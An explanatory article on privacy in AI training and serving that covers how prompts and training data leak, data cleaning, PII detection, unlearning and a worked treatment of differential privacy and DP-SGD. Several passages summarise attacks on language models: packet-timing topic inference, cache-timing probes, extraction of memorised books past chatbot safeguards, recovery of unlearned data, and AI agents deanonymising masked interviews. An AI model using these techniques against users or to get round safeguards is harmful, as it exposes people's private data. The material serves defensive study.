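# Privacy-preserving techniques in training and serving AI models, and what developers should tell users about them

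## How training data and prompts can leak

Privacy-preserving machine learning uses techniques that limit what anyone can find out about the people behind the data when AI models are built and run. Two kinds of data need protection. Training data is the text, images or records a model learns from. Prompts are what users send to a finished model, including any attached files. The two leak in different ways, and most techniques protect only one of them.

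### Training, fine-tuning and serving

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, a program uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training is the process that sets the weights. A computer runs documents through the model and adjusts the weights, step by step, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

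loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model would do best on this measure if it had memorized the next token after every passage in its training data. Developers hope the model will learn general patterns instead, and with enough text it mostly does. But the formula does not distinguish learning English grammar from storing somebody's phone number.

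Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Google's dataset for *VaultGemma* (2025), a fairly small model, contains 13 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific collection, such as sample conversations or a hospital's notes. A company (the operator) then runs the finished model for users, which is called serving. The server computes the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next. The operator may be the developer or another firm, and it often rents its computers from a cloud host.

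Serving a model does not change its weights, so a sentence typed into a chatbot does not become part of the model unless somebody adds it to a training set.

### One sentence on its way through a service

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses an insurance appeal as its example of a routine task that obliges the user to disclose a diagnosis and money trouble. A user might type, "Write an appeal to my insurer, which won't pay for my chemotherapy. I'm two months behind on rent."

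**In transit.** The user's device encrypts the sentence with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic. Someone watching the network cannot read it but can see its size, because an encrypted chunk is as long as the original plus a constant. Chat services send the answer in small pieces as the model generates it, so the watcher sees a sequence of sizes and pauses. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on only the packet sizes and timings. For 17 of the models, the classifiers distinguished the topic from the unrelated questions almost perfectly (above 98% on a scale where 100% is perfect). They project that if one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could identify 5–20% of the conversations about it on 17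 models without a false alarm.

That last figure is an extrapolation from one topic in a controlled test, and real traffic would be messier. Microsoft's blog post about its paper *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have deployed protections. OpenAI, for example, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own Azure service no longer a practical one, but *Whisper Leak* evaluates three defenses and finds that each weakened the attack and none stopped it completely.

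**In the server's memory.** TLS protects the sentence only until it reaches the server. In ordinary serving the model needs the actual tokens, so the sentence stays in readable form while the server works on the answer, and whoever controls the machine could in principle read it. Other users can sometimes learn about it through the cache, where servers keep intermediate results from earlier prompts to reuse when the same text comes again. *CachePrune* (2026) describes an attack in which someone sends a guess at another user's text and times the response. An unusually fast reply suggests that the text was already in the cache. Because the attacker has to guess the wording, the attack is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to reading strangers' chats. Operators can prevent it by not sharing caches between users, but this makes serving considerably slower and uses considerably more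 memory. Practice varies, so *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) used response times to check whether commercial services share caches per user, per organization or globally.

Operators commonly log prompts and answers for chat history, debugging or detecting misuse, which exposes them to ordinary security failures. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to the AI service 302.ai. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), though nobody has confirmed malicious access. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists business documents among the files as well.

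The log may also belong to a company the user has never heard of. Fireworks AI, a supplier for other firms' AI products, disclosed a breach in November 2026 that exposed some Notion AI chats (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*).

A test by the security firm Dragos suggests that such leaks are not isolated events. From July to November 2026, the researcher HD Moore and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique fake secret such as a password or the key to an empty cloud account. Each secret went to one provider, once, so any attempt to use it showed which provider it had leaked through. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, reports that three providers had suffered breaches without knowing it, that resellers logged prompts, and that privacy settings were ignored.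 BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that strangers used the cloud keys. The test probably undercounts leaks, because it detects people who try to use a secret but not those who only read a prompt, such as one about chemotherapy.

Employees investigating misuse and contractors grading answers can also open stored conversations as part of their normal work. A court can order the operator to produce them.

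An operator may add users' conversations to the training data for its next model, perhaps after removing names, but the ideas remain. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, it emerged that mathematicians working on related results had used the company's Codex tools with unpublished drafts. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI denied any ties to other research. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that the mathematicians' private work had trained the model behind the proof, but reported that OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from their usage had helped improve its models.

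**In another user's output.** Carlini and colleagues warn that a chatbot might reveal one user's phone number in response to another user's question. Memorized text can appear even when nobody is attacking the model. They found a memorized training passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3. The insurance appeal could surface this way only if the operator trained on it, the model memorized it, and a later prompt brought it out. Since 2020, researchers have studied how often models memorize text and how often prompts bring it out.

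### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction. A model has memorized a piece of training data if its weights encode that piece in some form. Extraction occurs when the model reproduces the memorized piece in its output. Extraction therefore proves memorization, but a failed attempt to extract a piece of data is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

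Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract training data from a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. Many researchers at the time assumed that such models would not leak, because a model that makes only a few passes over a huge dataset performs about as well on new text as on its training text. The team generated three sets of 200,000 samples and ranked them by six measures designed to detect memorization, such as whether GPT-2 gave a passage a much higher probability than a smaller model did. They picked 1,800 candidates from the top of these rankings and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 contained text memorized from the training data. One gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the extracted passages appeared in only one training document. Average performance had hidden this memorization because the model stored only a few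 passages whole.

Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* that at least 0.1% of GPT-2's outputs contain long strings copied from its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, a hundredfold range that leaves the actual rate quite uncertain. It also reports that models more readily memorize sequences that occur many times.

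One difficulty is deciding which outputs count as leaked training data. Repeating a sentence from the prompt on request reveals nothing about a chatbot's training, and short phrases can match the training data by chance. The usual minimum is a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows why the length matters. In its experiment, the model OLMo 2 completed passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and from similar articles it had never trained on. When the endings were ten tokens long, the model reproduced the unfamiliar text about 24% as often as the familiar text. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions from the training data were therefore good guesses rather than memorized text.

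The same comparison gives an example of memorization without extraction. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage from a book counted as memorized if the model's probability of generating it exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ exceeds the threshold for any of these books and so counts as memorized, but an attacker sampling at random would need about 10²⁰ attempts to see it.

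Commercial chatbots have safeguards against copying, but these are only partly effective. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models that were on the market in 2025. When simply asked to continue the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of it nearly word for word, while the other two refused. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also close to the worst case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. The older GPT-2 result is more relevant to a private sentence that occurs only once in the training data.

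In membership inference, which has a narrower goal than extraction, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a model that a hospital trained on patients with a certain disease. Learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that the person has the disease. In the paper's method, the attacker trains imitation models on data they control, compares how those models behave on records inside and outside their training sets, and looks for the same difference in the target model. On a Texas hospital dataset, this method was right more than 70% of the time.

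Membership inference does much worse against large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to make the attack as strong as possible. Under typical training conditions, its score stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Repetition helped the attacker, raising the score from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model made two passes through half the data instead of one pass through all of it. Small datasets are also riskier, which is why *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) treats membership inference as a serious threat for models built on small groups of hospital patients. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a passage could be extracted and how easily its membership could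 be inferred, so a developer can't use a test for one risk to rule out the other.

### The observers, and what each technique hides from them

Five kinds of observer matter here:

- Other users have only the service itself: its answers and its response times.
- Outside attackers may watch the network, break into storage, or study a model whose weights they have downloaded or stolen.
- The operator's staff can reach whatever the operator processes or stores.
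- The cloud host owns the machines on which all this happens.
- Courts and governments can compel any of these companies to hand over what they have, and some governments can watch the network as well.

Each entry in the table is the data that a technique hides, at least partly, from the observer named at the top of the column. A dash means the technique hides nothing from that observer.

| Technique | Other users | Outside attackers | Operator's staff | Cloud host | Courts and governments |
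|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data (removing personal details before training) | Training data | Training data | – | – | – |
| Differential privacy (a mathematical limit on the influence of one unit of data) | Training data | Training data | – | – | – |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation (devices train locally, and the server gets only the sum of their updates) | – | Training data | Training data | Training data | Training data |
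| TLS | – | Prompt in transit | – | – | Prompt in transit |
| Trusted execution environment (hardware that locks the machine's owner out of a program's memory), used for serving | – | Prompt in memory | Prompt in memory | Prompt in memory | Prompt in memory |
| Homomorphic encryption (computing on data without decrypting it), used for serving | Prompt in memory | Prompt in memory | Prompt in memory | Prompt in memory | Prompt in memory |
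| Zero data retention (a promise to keep no prompts or answers) | Stored prompts | Stored prompts | Stored prompts | – | Stored prompts |

No row in the table covers both training data and prompts. A model trained with the strictest differential privacy still has to process the chemotherapy sentence in readable form to answer it. Protected hardware can hide that sentence from everyone who runs the data center, but the model can still output a stranger's address from its pretraining data. Cleaning and differential privacy also leave the original records with whoever collected them, so the table shows dashes for staff, hosts and courts. Federated learning, by contrast, keeps the records on people's devices, but the finished model may still have memorized some of them. Zero data retention binds only the company that promises it, so the host's column is empty in that row.

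### "Private" from whom?

The term "private AI" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify whose data is protected, from whom, or at what stage. *VaultGemma* criticizes the common practice of fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model with differential privacy and calling the result private, warning of a "false sense of security". The label is accurate for the fine-tuning data, but the model may still contain whatever it memorized during pretraining.

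Doing this with a hospital's patient notes would give the patients real protection against someone who queries the model. It would not protect people whose contact details were on the pretraining web pages, a doctor who types a new case into the finished system, or the patient in that case, who may never have used a chatbot.

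## Removing personal information before and after training

The most direct way to stop a model from leaking a phone number is to keep the number out of its training data. In an overview of its privacy measures, OpenAI (2025) says it leaves out some sources, removes duplicates, masks personal details in what remains, and separates users' conversations from their accounts before training on them.

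### Leaving out sources

The first step is to narrow the list of possible sources. OpenAI says it excludes sites that mainly collect personal information, sources with restricted access, and sites known for spam or illegal content. Opt-outs also take effect at this stage. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away, and ChatGPT users can turn off the use of their conversations for training.

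Only whoever controls a page or account can opt out, and that often isn't the person the text is about. For example, a patient can't change the settings on the account their doctor uses to type up their case. Following robots.txt is also voluntary, and excluding a people-search site doesn't remove a phone number that also appears in a club newsletter.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes extra copies of long passages from a collection of documents, leaving one of each, to reduce memorization. Every copy of a passage adds its own terms to the loss, so training repeatedly pushes the weights toward that exact wording.

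In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that a model produces a passage that appears ten times in its training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. They had no explanation for why the increase was so much steeper than proportional. They also compared a model trained on a large web dataset with one trained on the same dataset after exact repeats were removed. In a million samples from each, the first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data and the second 68,090, about a twentieth as many. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact ratios may not hold for current models.

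The experiment removed only exact repeats of at least 50 tokens. A phone number is much shorter than that, so if one appears on a hundred otherwise different pages, all hundred copies would stay in the data. Reworded passages also stay, as does text that occurs only once. Models rarely reproduce text they have seen only once, but *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough to remove bank passwords or medical records.

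### Detecting and masking personal details

The next step returns the same text with placeholders where the personal details were. Older tools rely largely on fixed patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and often miss details that only the context reveals. Newer ones use a language model. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a detector small enough to run on a laptop. The model card from OpenAI (2026) explains how it works, which the sentence "Call Ruth Abara on 555-0142" can illustrate:

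1. The software splits the sentence into tokens.
2. For each token, the model computes the probability of 33 labels. One label means "not personal". The other 32 combine eight categories (names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords) with four positions: the start, middle or end of a detail, or a detail that is only one token long. A chatbot predicts each token from the text before it, but this model also uses the text after it.
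3. A search procedure chooses the best sequence of labels for the whole text. It rules out impossible combinations, such as the start of a name followed directly by the middle of a phone number. If each name is one token, "Ruth" gets the label for the start of a name and "Abara" the label for the end.
4. A program replaces each labeled stretch, which gives "Call [name] on [phone number]".

A detector's precision is the share of the text it flags that is personal, and its recall is the share of the personal text that it flags. Low precision removes useful text from the training data, while low recall leaves in personal details that could expose people. On a benchmark of synthetic documents, OpenAI reports 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall, or 96.79% and 98.08% after correcting labels it considered wrong. Even with 98% recall, a detector would leave 20 million tokens of personal details in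 a training set that contained a billion of them.

Recall also depends heavily on context. In a separate test reported in the model card, Privacy Filter caught 92% of phone numbers when a phrase like "my home number" came before the number, 57% when the phrase came after it, and 32% when the number stood alone.

An outside evaluation, Uppala's *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), found much weaker results on some kinds of text. On a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, Privacy Filter got 0.86 on one set of synthetic personal data but only 0.46 on medical questions and 0.45 on legal ones. Part of the drop comes from how the medical and legal questions were labeled. According to OpenAI's model card, the labels cover only the person asking the question, so the filter loses points for masking anyone else's details. Even so, its recall on the medical questions was 82%, so it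 missed or misjudged the boundaries of nearly one detail in five.

People also disagree on what to mask, so no detector can satisfy everyone when the answer depends on context. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 85 participants' redactions with its own labels. Participants matched the labels for 89.4% of the details marked as sensitive in every context, but for only 47.7% of those marked as depending on context. For example, a phone number in a public directory is less sensitive than the same number in a medical record.

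### What a masked text still reveals

Even perfect detection of names and numbers can leave a person easy to identify. Consider an invented example:

> Ruth Abara, 555-0142, is the only veterinarian in Tarn Hollow. She closed her practice in March to start treatment for multiple sclerosis.

With the name and phone number masked, it becomes:

> [Name], [phone number], is the only veterinarian in Tarn Hollow. She closed her practice in March to start treatment for multiple sclerosis.

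Everyone in Tarn Hollow would still recognize the person, and a stranger could identify them with one web search. The masked version also reveals the diagnosis, probably the detail Abara would most want to hide. A stricter filter might also mask the town, but Privacy Filter's eight categories don't include jobs or illnesses.

Language models have made this kind of detective work easy. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, so they knew who each subject was. They asked AI models to identify the subjects, in most cases with web search. They then tested defenses on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. Masking names and other standard identifiers lowered the models' average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of these interviews. The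 models could identify people from ordinary wording, such as a description of a role together with a project and a time period.

Those percentages overstate the danger to an average person, because the subjects had all discussed themselves publicly online and the sample left out anyone the models had failed to identify. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real, anonymized interviews that Anthropic had published, and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checking. They couldn't be certain these matches were correct because they didn't have the true names.

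Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better than masking and cut the average success rate to 34.2%. But false details can ruin the text for its intended use, as when an insurance appeal names the wrong disease. In experiments on prompts, Liu and colleagues found that when a user wanted a practical task done, inventing a health detail harmed the answer far more than omitting it.

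### De-identifying product logs

Operators that train on users' conversations face the same problem. They start with logs that link each conversation to an account. OpenAI says it separates conversations from accounts and filters out identifying information, so the resulting text should have no link to a user. That protects against someone searching the training set for a customer's name.

Text can reveal who wrote it even when the writer's name has been removed. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified pseudonymous Hacker News users from what they had written. They also split individual Reddit users' histories into earlier and later parts and matched the parts to each other. A log that groups one person's conversations under a random number contains similar material.

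De-identification protects an unpublished idea even less. A filter would remove a mathematician's name from a draft proof but leave the proof, because no category of personal information covers it. Nothing would then connect the proof to its author. The Navier–Stokes dispute raised this concern, although Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI later ruled out any influence from one mathematician's prompts over the previous two months.

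### Removing information from a trained model

Sometimes a developer learns only after training that the dataset contains a personal detail, perhaps because the person asks to have it deleted. Deleting the record from the dataset doesn't change the weights of the trained model.

A developer can remove a person's record by deleting it from the training data and retraining the model from scratch. The new model can't have memorized a record it never processed, provided the developer found and deleted every copy. Full retraining costs about as much as the original training, so developers can't do it for each request. They can wait and leave the record out of the next model they train, but the old model may stay in use for some time.

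Machine unlearning is the cheaper substitute. It changes a trained model so that, on the chosen data, it behaves like one that never trained on them, as *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) defines it. Some methods only alter the prompt or the way the software picks tokens, and the original weights, with whatever they contain, stay as they were. Others continue training with the goal partly reversed. In one common version, the developer adjusts the weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

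loss on the records to forget − λ × loss on a sample of records to keep

A high loss on a record means the model gives the record's exact wording a low probability. The second term protects the model's other abilities, and λ sets how much weight those abilities get. The developer needs the records the model should forget and some ordinary data, and a short training run produces the modified model.

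Such a model can stop producing a detail but still retain it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained models on the invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 fictional people until the models had memorized them all. They then tried to remove some of the details with five unlearning methods. After one method, the model gave only nonsense when asked for the deleted postcodes, which is a perfect score by the usual measure. But with full access to the model, they recovered nearly 97% of the postcode information. They recovered none of the deleted details from a comparison model that had never trained on them.

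The postcode test covered only five fictional people, and the models had learned the details in fine-tuning, so the figure is weak evidence of how much would survive in a commercial model. The other kinds of detail were also recoverable to varying degrees. One of the five methods resisted recovery better than the rest but still left traces. The audit required access to the model's internals, which ordinary chatbot users don't have, so the result matters most for models that anyone can download.

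A developer can't confirm a deletion just by asking the model questions. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, removed invented facts from a model in English. The model then passed a standard test of forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi. They conclude that broader testing gives better evidence of deletion but can't certify it.

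*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that after a language model had unlearned one record, it could still answer questions about similar ones. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) cites research suggesting that unlearning can also weaken the privacy of people whose data stays in the model.

### Blocking outputs

The last chance to stop a leak is when the model answers. A developer can train the model to refuse requests for private information, as OpenAI says it does even for information available online. An operator can also run separate software that checks each answer and blocks it if it contains, say, a home address or a long passage from the training data. Neither method removes the memorized text from the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the separate software.

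These safeguards work best on details with a recognizable form. When Wen and Li instructed their models not to identify anyone, the average success rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a bigger drop than from any change to the text. But 58% of the answers that withheld the name still described the person in some detail. One left out the name of a research fellow in biochemical engineering but gave the fellow's two institutions and an unusual job title, so a filter that searched for the name would have let it through.

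Most of these measures take little compute, and some barely reduce accuracy, so developers have little reason to skip them. Privacy Filter labels a text in a single pass, and Kandpal and colleagues report that deduplication speeds up training without making the model worse at predicting text. But of these measures, only full retraining can guarantee anything to a particular person, and only for the records the developer removes. A recall of 98% is an average over a benchmark, and a detector doesn't protect someone whose unusual name it always misses. Differential privacy also offers a guarantee, but Kandpal and colleagues note that developers still need to remove duplicates, because many copies of the same text can together have a large effect on the model.

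## Differential privacy and how a model is trained with it

Differential privacy (DP) uses randomness added by the developer to limit how much any one unit of data can change the result of a computation. The limit applies whether the unit contains a diagnosis or a recipe, so DP works without identifying personal details, which a filter must do before it can remove them.

Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, illustrates the idea with a survey about illegal drugs. Each participant flips a coin in secret. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user therefore says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so a yes suggests drug use but doesn't prove it. Researchers can still estimate how many participants use drugs. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 of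 the answers were random and about 250 of those were yes, which leaves about 150 yeses among about 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

### The definition

A computation A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- A is the whole computation, including its random choices. In training, A starts from the dataset and ends with the finished weights.
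- D and D′ are neighbors, meaning that they differ in one unit of data. D might contain a certain patient's record, and D′ everything except that record.
- S is any group of results that somebody might care about, such as all the models that complete "Ruth Abara's number is" correctly.
- P is probability, and ∈ means "is in". The probabilities come only from the computation's random choices, since the data are fixed.
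- ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor by which one unit can change a probability. The factor is e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If ε and δ are both 0, the data have no effect on the model, which makes it useless.
- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that factor.

D and D′ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. In the drug survey the factor is 3 (75% divided by 25%), which makes ε about 1.1, and δ is 0.

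*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, explains why δ has to be tiny. In the worst case, a computation could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that would expose one record on average, so developers choose a δ well below 1 divided by the number of records. With the noise that developers add in training, the protection weakens gradually instead. Rare outcomes reveal somewhat more than ε allows, and rarer ones reveal still more. Ted therefore considers "the probability that something goes wrong" a simplified description of δ.

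Papers also define neighboring datasets differently. In some, one dataset becomes the other by adding or removing a record, while in others it does so by replacing a record, which combines a removal and an addition. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that the same ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement definition.

### From ε to odds

An observer's odds that a record was in the training data are the probability that it was divided by the probability that it wasn't. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* uses Bayes' rule to show that, ignoring δ, seeing the result can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. If the observer starts with a 50% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 1, the odds can rise to about 7.4 to 1 (88%) at ε = 2 and about 2,981 to 1 (99.97%) at ε = 8.

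| Belief before seeing the model | Highest belief afterwards at ε = 1 | At ε = 2 | At ε = 5 | At ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 99.97% |

These are upper bounds that hold even against an observer who already knows every other record in the dataset, and most attackers know far less. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, state precisely how DP, with or without δ, limits what observers can conclude, whatever outside knowledge they have. Still, at ε = 8 the guarantee barely limits what an observer could conclude about whether a record was used.

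The same ε gives more protection against extraction. Suppose a seven-digit phone number appears in only one record, and an attacker using a model that never trained on that record has a one in ten million chance of guessing the number. At ε = 8, training on the record can raise that chance to at most 2,981 in ten million, or about 1 in 3,400, plus δ.

Ponomareva and colleagues call an ε of 1 or less strong, and an ε of up to 10 reasonable for many applications. They say a guarantee with an ε above 10 isn't enough evidence of anonymity by itself. They concede that 10 can look dubious, since it allows a factor of about 22,000. They partly defend it by pointing out that DP has worked well against known attacks even at high ε, though somebody may invent a better attack. They also expect better mathematics to prove lower values for the same training, which has already happened several times.

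No useful value of ε makes it impossible to identify someone. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example in which a seller of DP software claims that its product does this.

### What DP doesn't prevent

A model trained with DP can still help people draw conclusions about a person from general facts. Suppose a model learns from a hospital's notes that cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, often damages hearing. Anyone who knows that their neighbor takes cisplatin can then infer that the neighbor may be losing their hearing. They could infer the same if the neighbor's notes had never been in the dataset, so this isn't a leak under DP's definition. A method that prevented such inferences would also prevent the model from learning medical facts.

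DP also doesn't restrict how the developer gets the data. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that it addresses anonymity but not consent, transparency or access to the original records. A developer could train on private messages without asking anyone and still satisfy the definition.

### Several computations, several copies

Privacy losses add up, a property known as composition. If a hospital publishes statistics with ε = 1 and later a model with ε = 2, both from the same patients' records, the two together have an ε of 3. Each computation makes its own random choices, so the factors e¹ and e² multiply to give e³. The δs also add up. If no patient's record is used for both the statistics and the model, the larger ε holds for everyone.

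Processing a differentially private result doesn't weaken its privacy guarantee, as long as the processing doesn't use the original data again. *A glossary of differential privacy terms* gives using a trained model as an example of this post-processing. A model trained with ε = 2 still has ε = 2 after a billion prompts, and an attacker can't weaken the guarantee by analyzing the weights.

Copies of a record weaken the guarantee. If a record appears k times, deleting it completely takes k removals, and each can change a probability by up to a factor of e^ε, for a combined factor of e^(kε). When δ is 0, a guarantee of ε for one copy is therefore only a guarantee of kε for all k. This rule is called group privacy, and it is why deduplication is still needed with DP. If δ isn't 0, it grows even faster than ε, to k × e^(kε) × δ. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, each user contributes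 up to 20 training examples, and the guarantee for one example is ε = 2 with a δ of 10⁻²⁴. For everything from one user, that becomes ε = 40 with a δ of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 40 allows a probability to change by a factor of more than 200 quadrillion, so the guarantee provides no meaningful protection.

An ε is therefore hard to interpret without its unit of privacy. A hospital could choose one note as the unit, or everything about one patient. If ε = 2 per note, the guarantee for a patient with 40 notes weakens to ε = 80. For language models, developers cut the training text into sequences of fixed length, and the unit is usually one sequence. Lengthening the sequences from 32 tokens to 128 changes what the guarantee covers, even if ε stays the same. For *VaultGemma*, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. If a sequence is repeated,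 each copy counts as a separate unit.

A developer can protect a whole person directly by grouping the training data by user and limiting each group's influence on the model. This usually gives a much stronger guarantee than extending a single-example guarantee to cover all of that person's examples.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the program takes a batch of examples and computes their gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. An unusual example, such as a string of digits unlike anything else in the data, can have a huge gradient and strongly shift the weights to fit it.

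Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, considered adding noise just once, to the finished weights. But in general nobody knows how far one example could have moved those weights, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, limits each example's influence and adds noise at every step. Here is one step for a toy model with two weights:

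1. **Sample a batch.** The program includes each example with the same small probability q, independently of the others. Suppose it expects two examples per batch and happens to draw two.
2. **Compute each example's gradient.** Ordinary training needs only the average, but DP-SGD needs every gradient separately. Say they are (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4).
3. **Clip.** The program divides each gradient g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and C is the clipping norm, the greatest length allowed. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and doesn't change.
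4. **Sum.** The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 1.2).
5. **Add noise.** For each weight, the program draws a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 1, it might draw (−0.5, 0.7), which makes the sum (0.4, 1.9).
6. **Average.** Dividing by the expected batch size, 2, gives (0.2, 0.95).
7. **Update.** The program multiplies this by the learning rate, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weights. One weight falls by 0.02 and the other by 0.095.
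8. **Account.** The program records the privacy cost of the step, so that training can stop before the total exceeds the developer's limit.

Without clipping and noise, the average would have been (1.65, 2.2), and over 90% of it would have come from the example with the larger gradient. After clipping, removing that example changes the sum from (0.9, 1.2) to (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 1. No example can change the sum by more than C, and the noise is large enough to blur a change of that size.

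The noise also hides most of what the model should learn from this toy batch. In a batch of thousands of examples, gradients that point the same way add up to a much larger sum, while the noise stays the same size.

Setting the clipping threshold C too low can distort the direction of the average gradient, while setting it too high adds more noise, because the noise scales with C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

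### Adding up the loss over thousands of steps

Suppose an observer sees the noisy sum (0.4, 1.9) and knows everything about the batch except whether it included the example with gradient (3, 4). Using the bell curve formula, they can calculate that this sum is about 2.1 times as likely with the example as without it. The natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.76, is the privacy loss of this outcome. If the noise had been (−0.8, −0.6) instead, the ratio would have been about 0.63 and the loss −0.46, so the observer would have had evidence that the example was not in the batch, even though it was.

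The privacy losses from all the steps add up, but over thousands of steps their random ups and downs partly cancel. Simple composition assumes the worst case at every step, while Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant tracks the probability distribution of the loss. For each step, it calculates numbers that describe the distribution (its moments, on a logarithmic scale), adds them up over all the steps, and converts the total into an ε for the chosen δ. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives an ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best general method before it.

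Both numbers describe the same training and the same model. Later accountants have lowered ε further. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, with one pass through a million records in batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, a newer accountant lowers ε from 1.2 to 0.59. One model's published ε may therefore be lower than another's only because it was calculated with a better accountant.

For a given δ, the standard calculation of ε uses only the noise multiplier, the sampling probability and the number of steps. The clipping norm C does not affect ε, because the noise is scaled in proportion to it. More steps or a higher sampling probability increases ε, and a higher noise multiplier reduces it.

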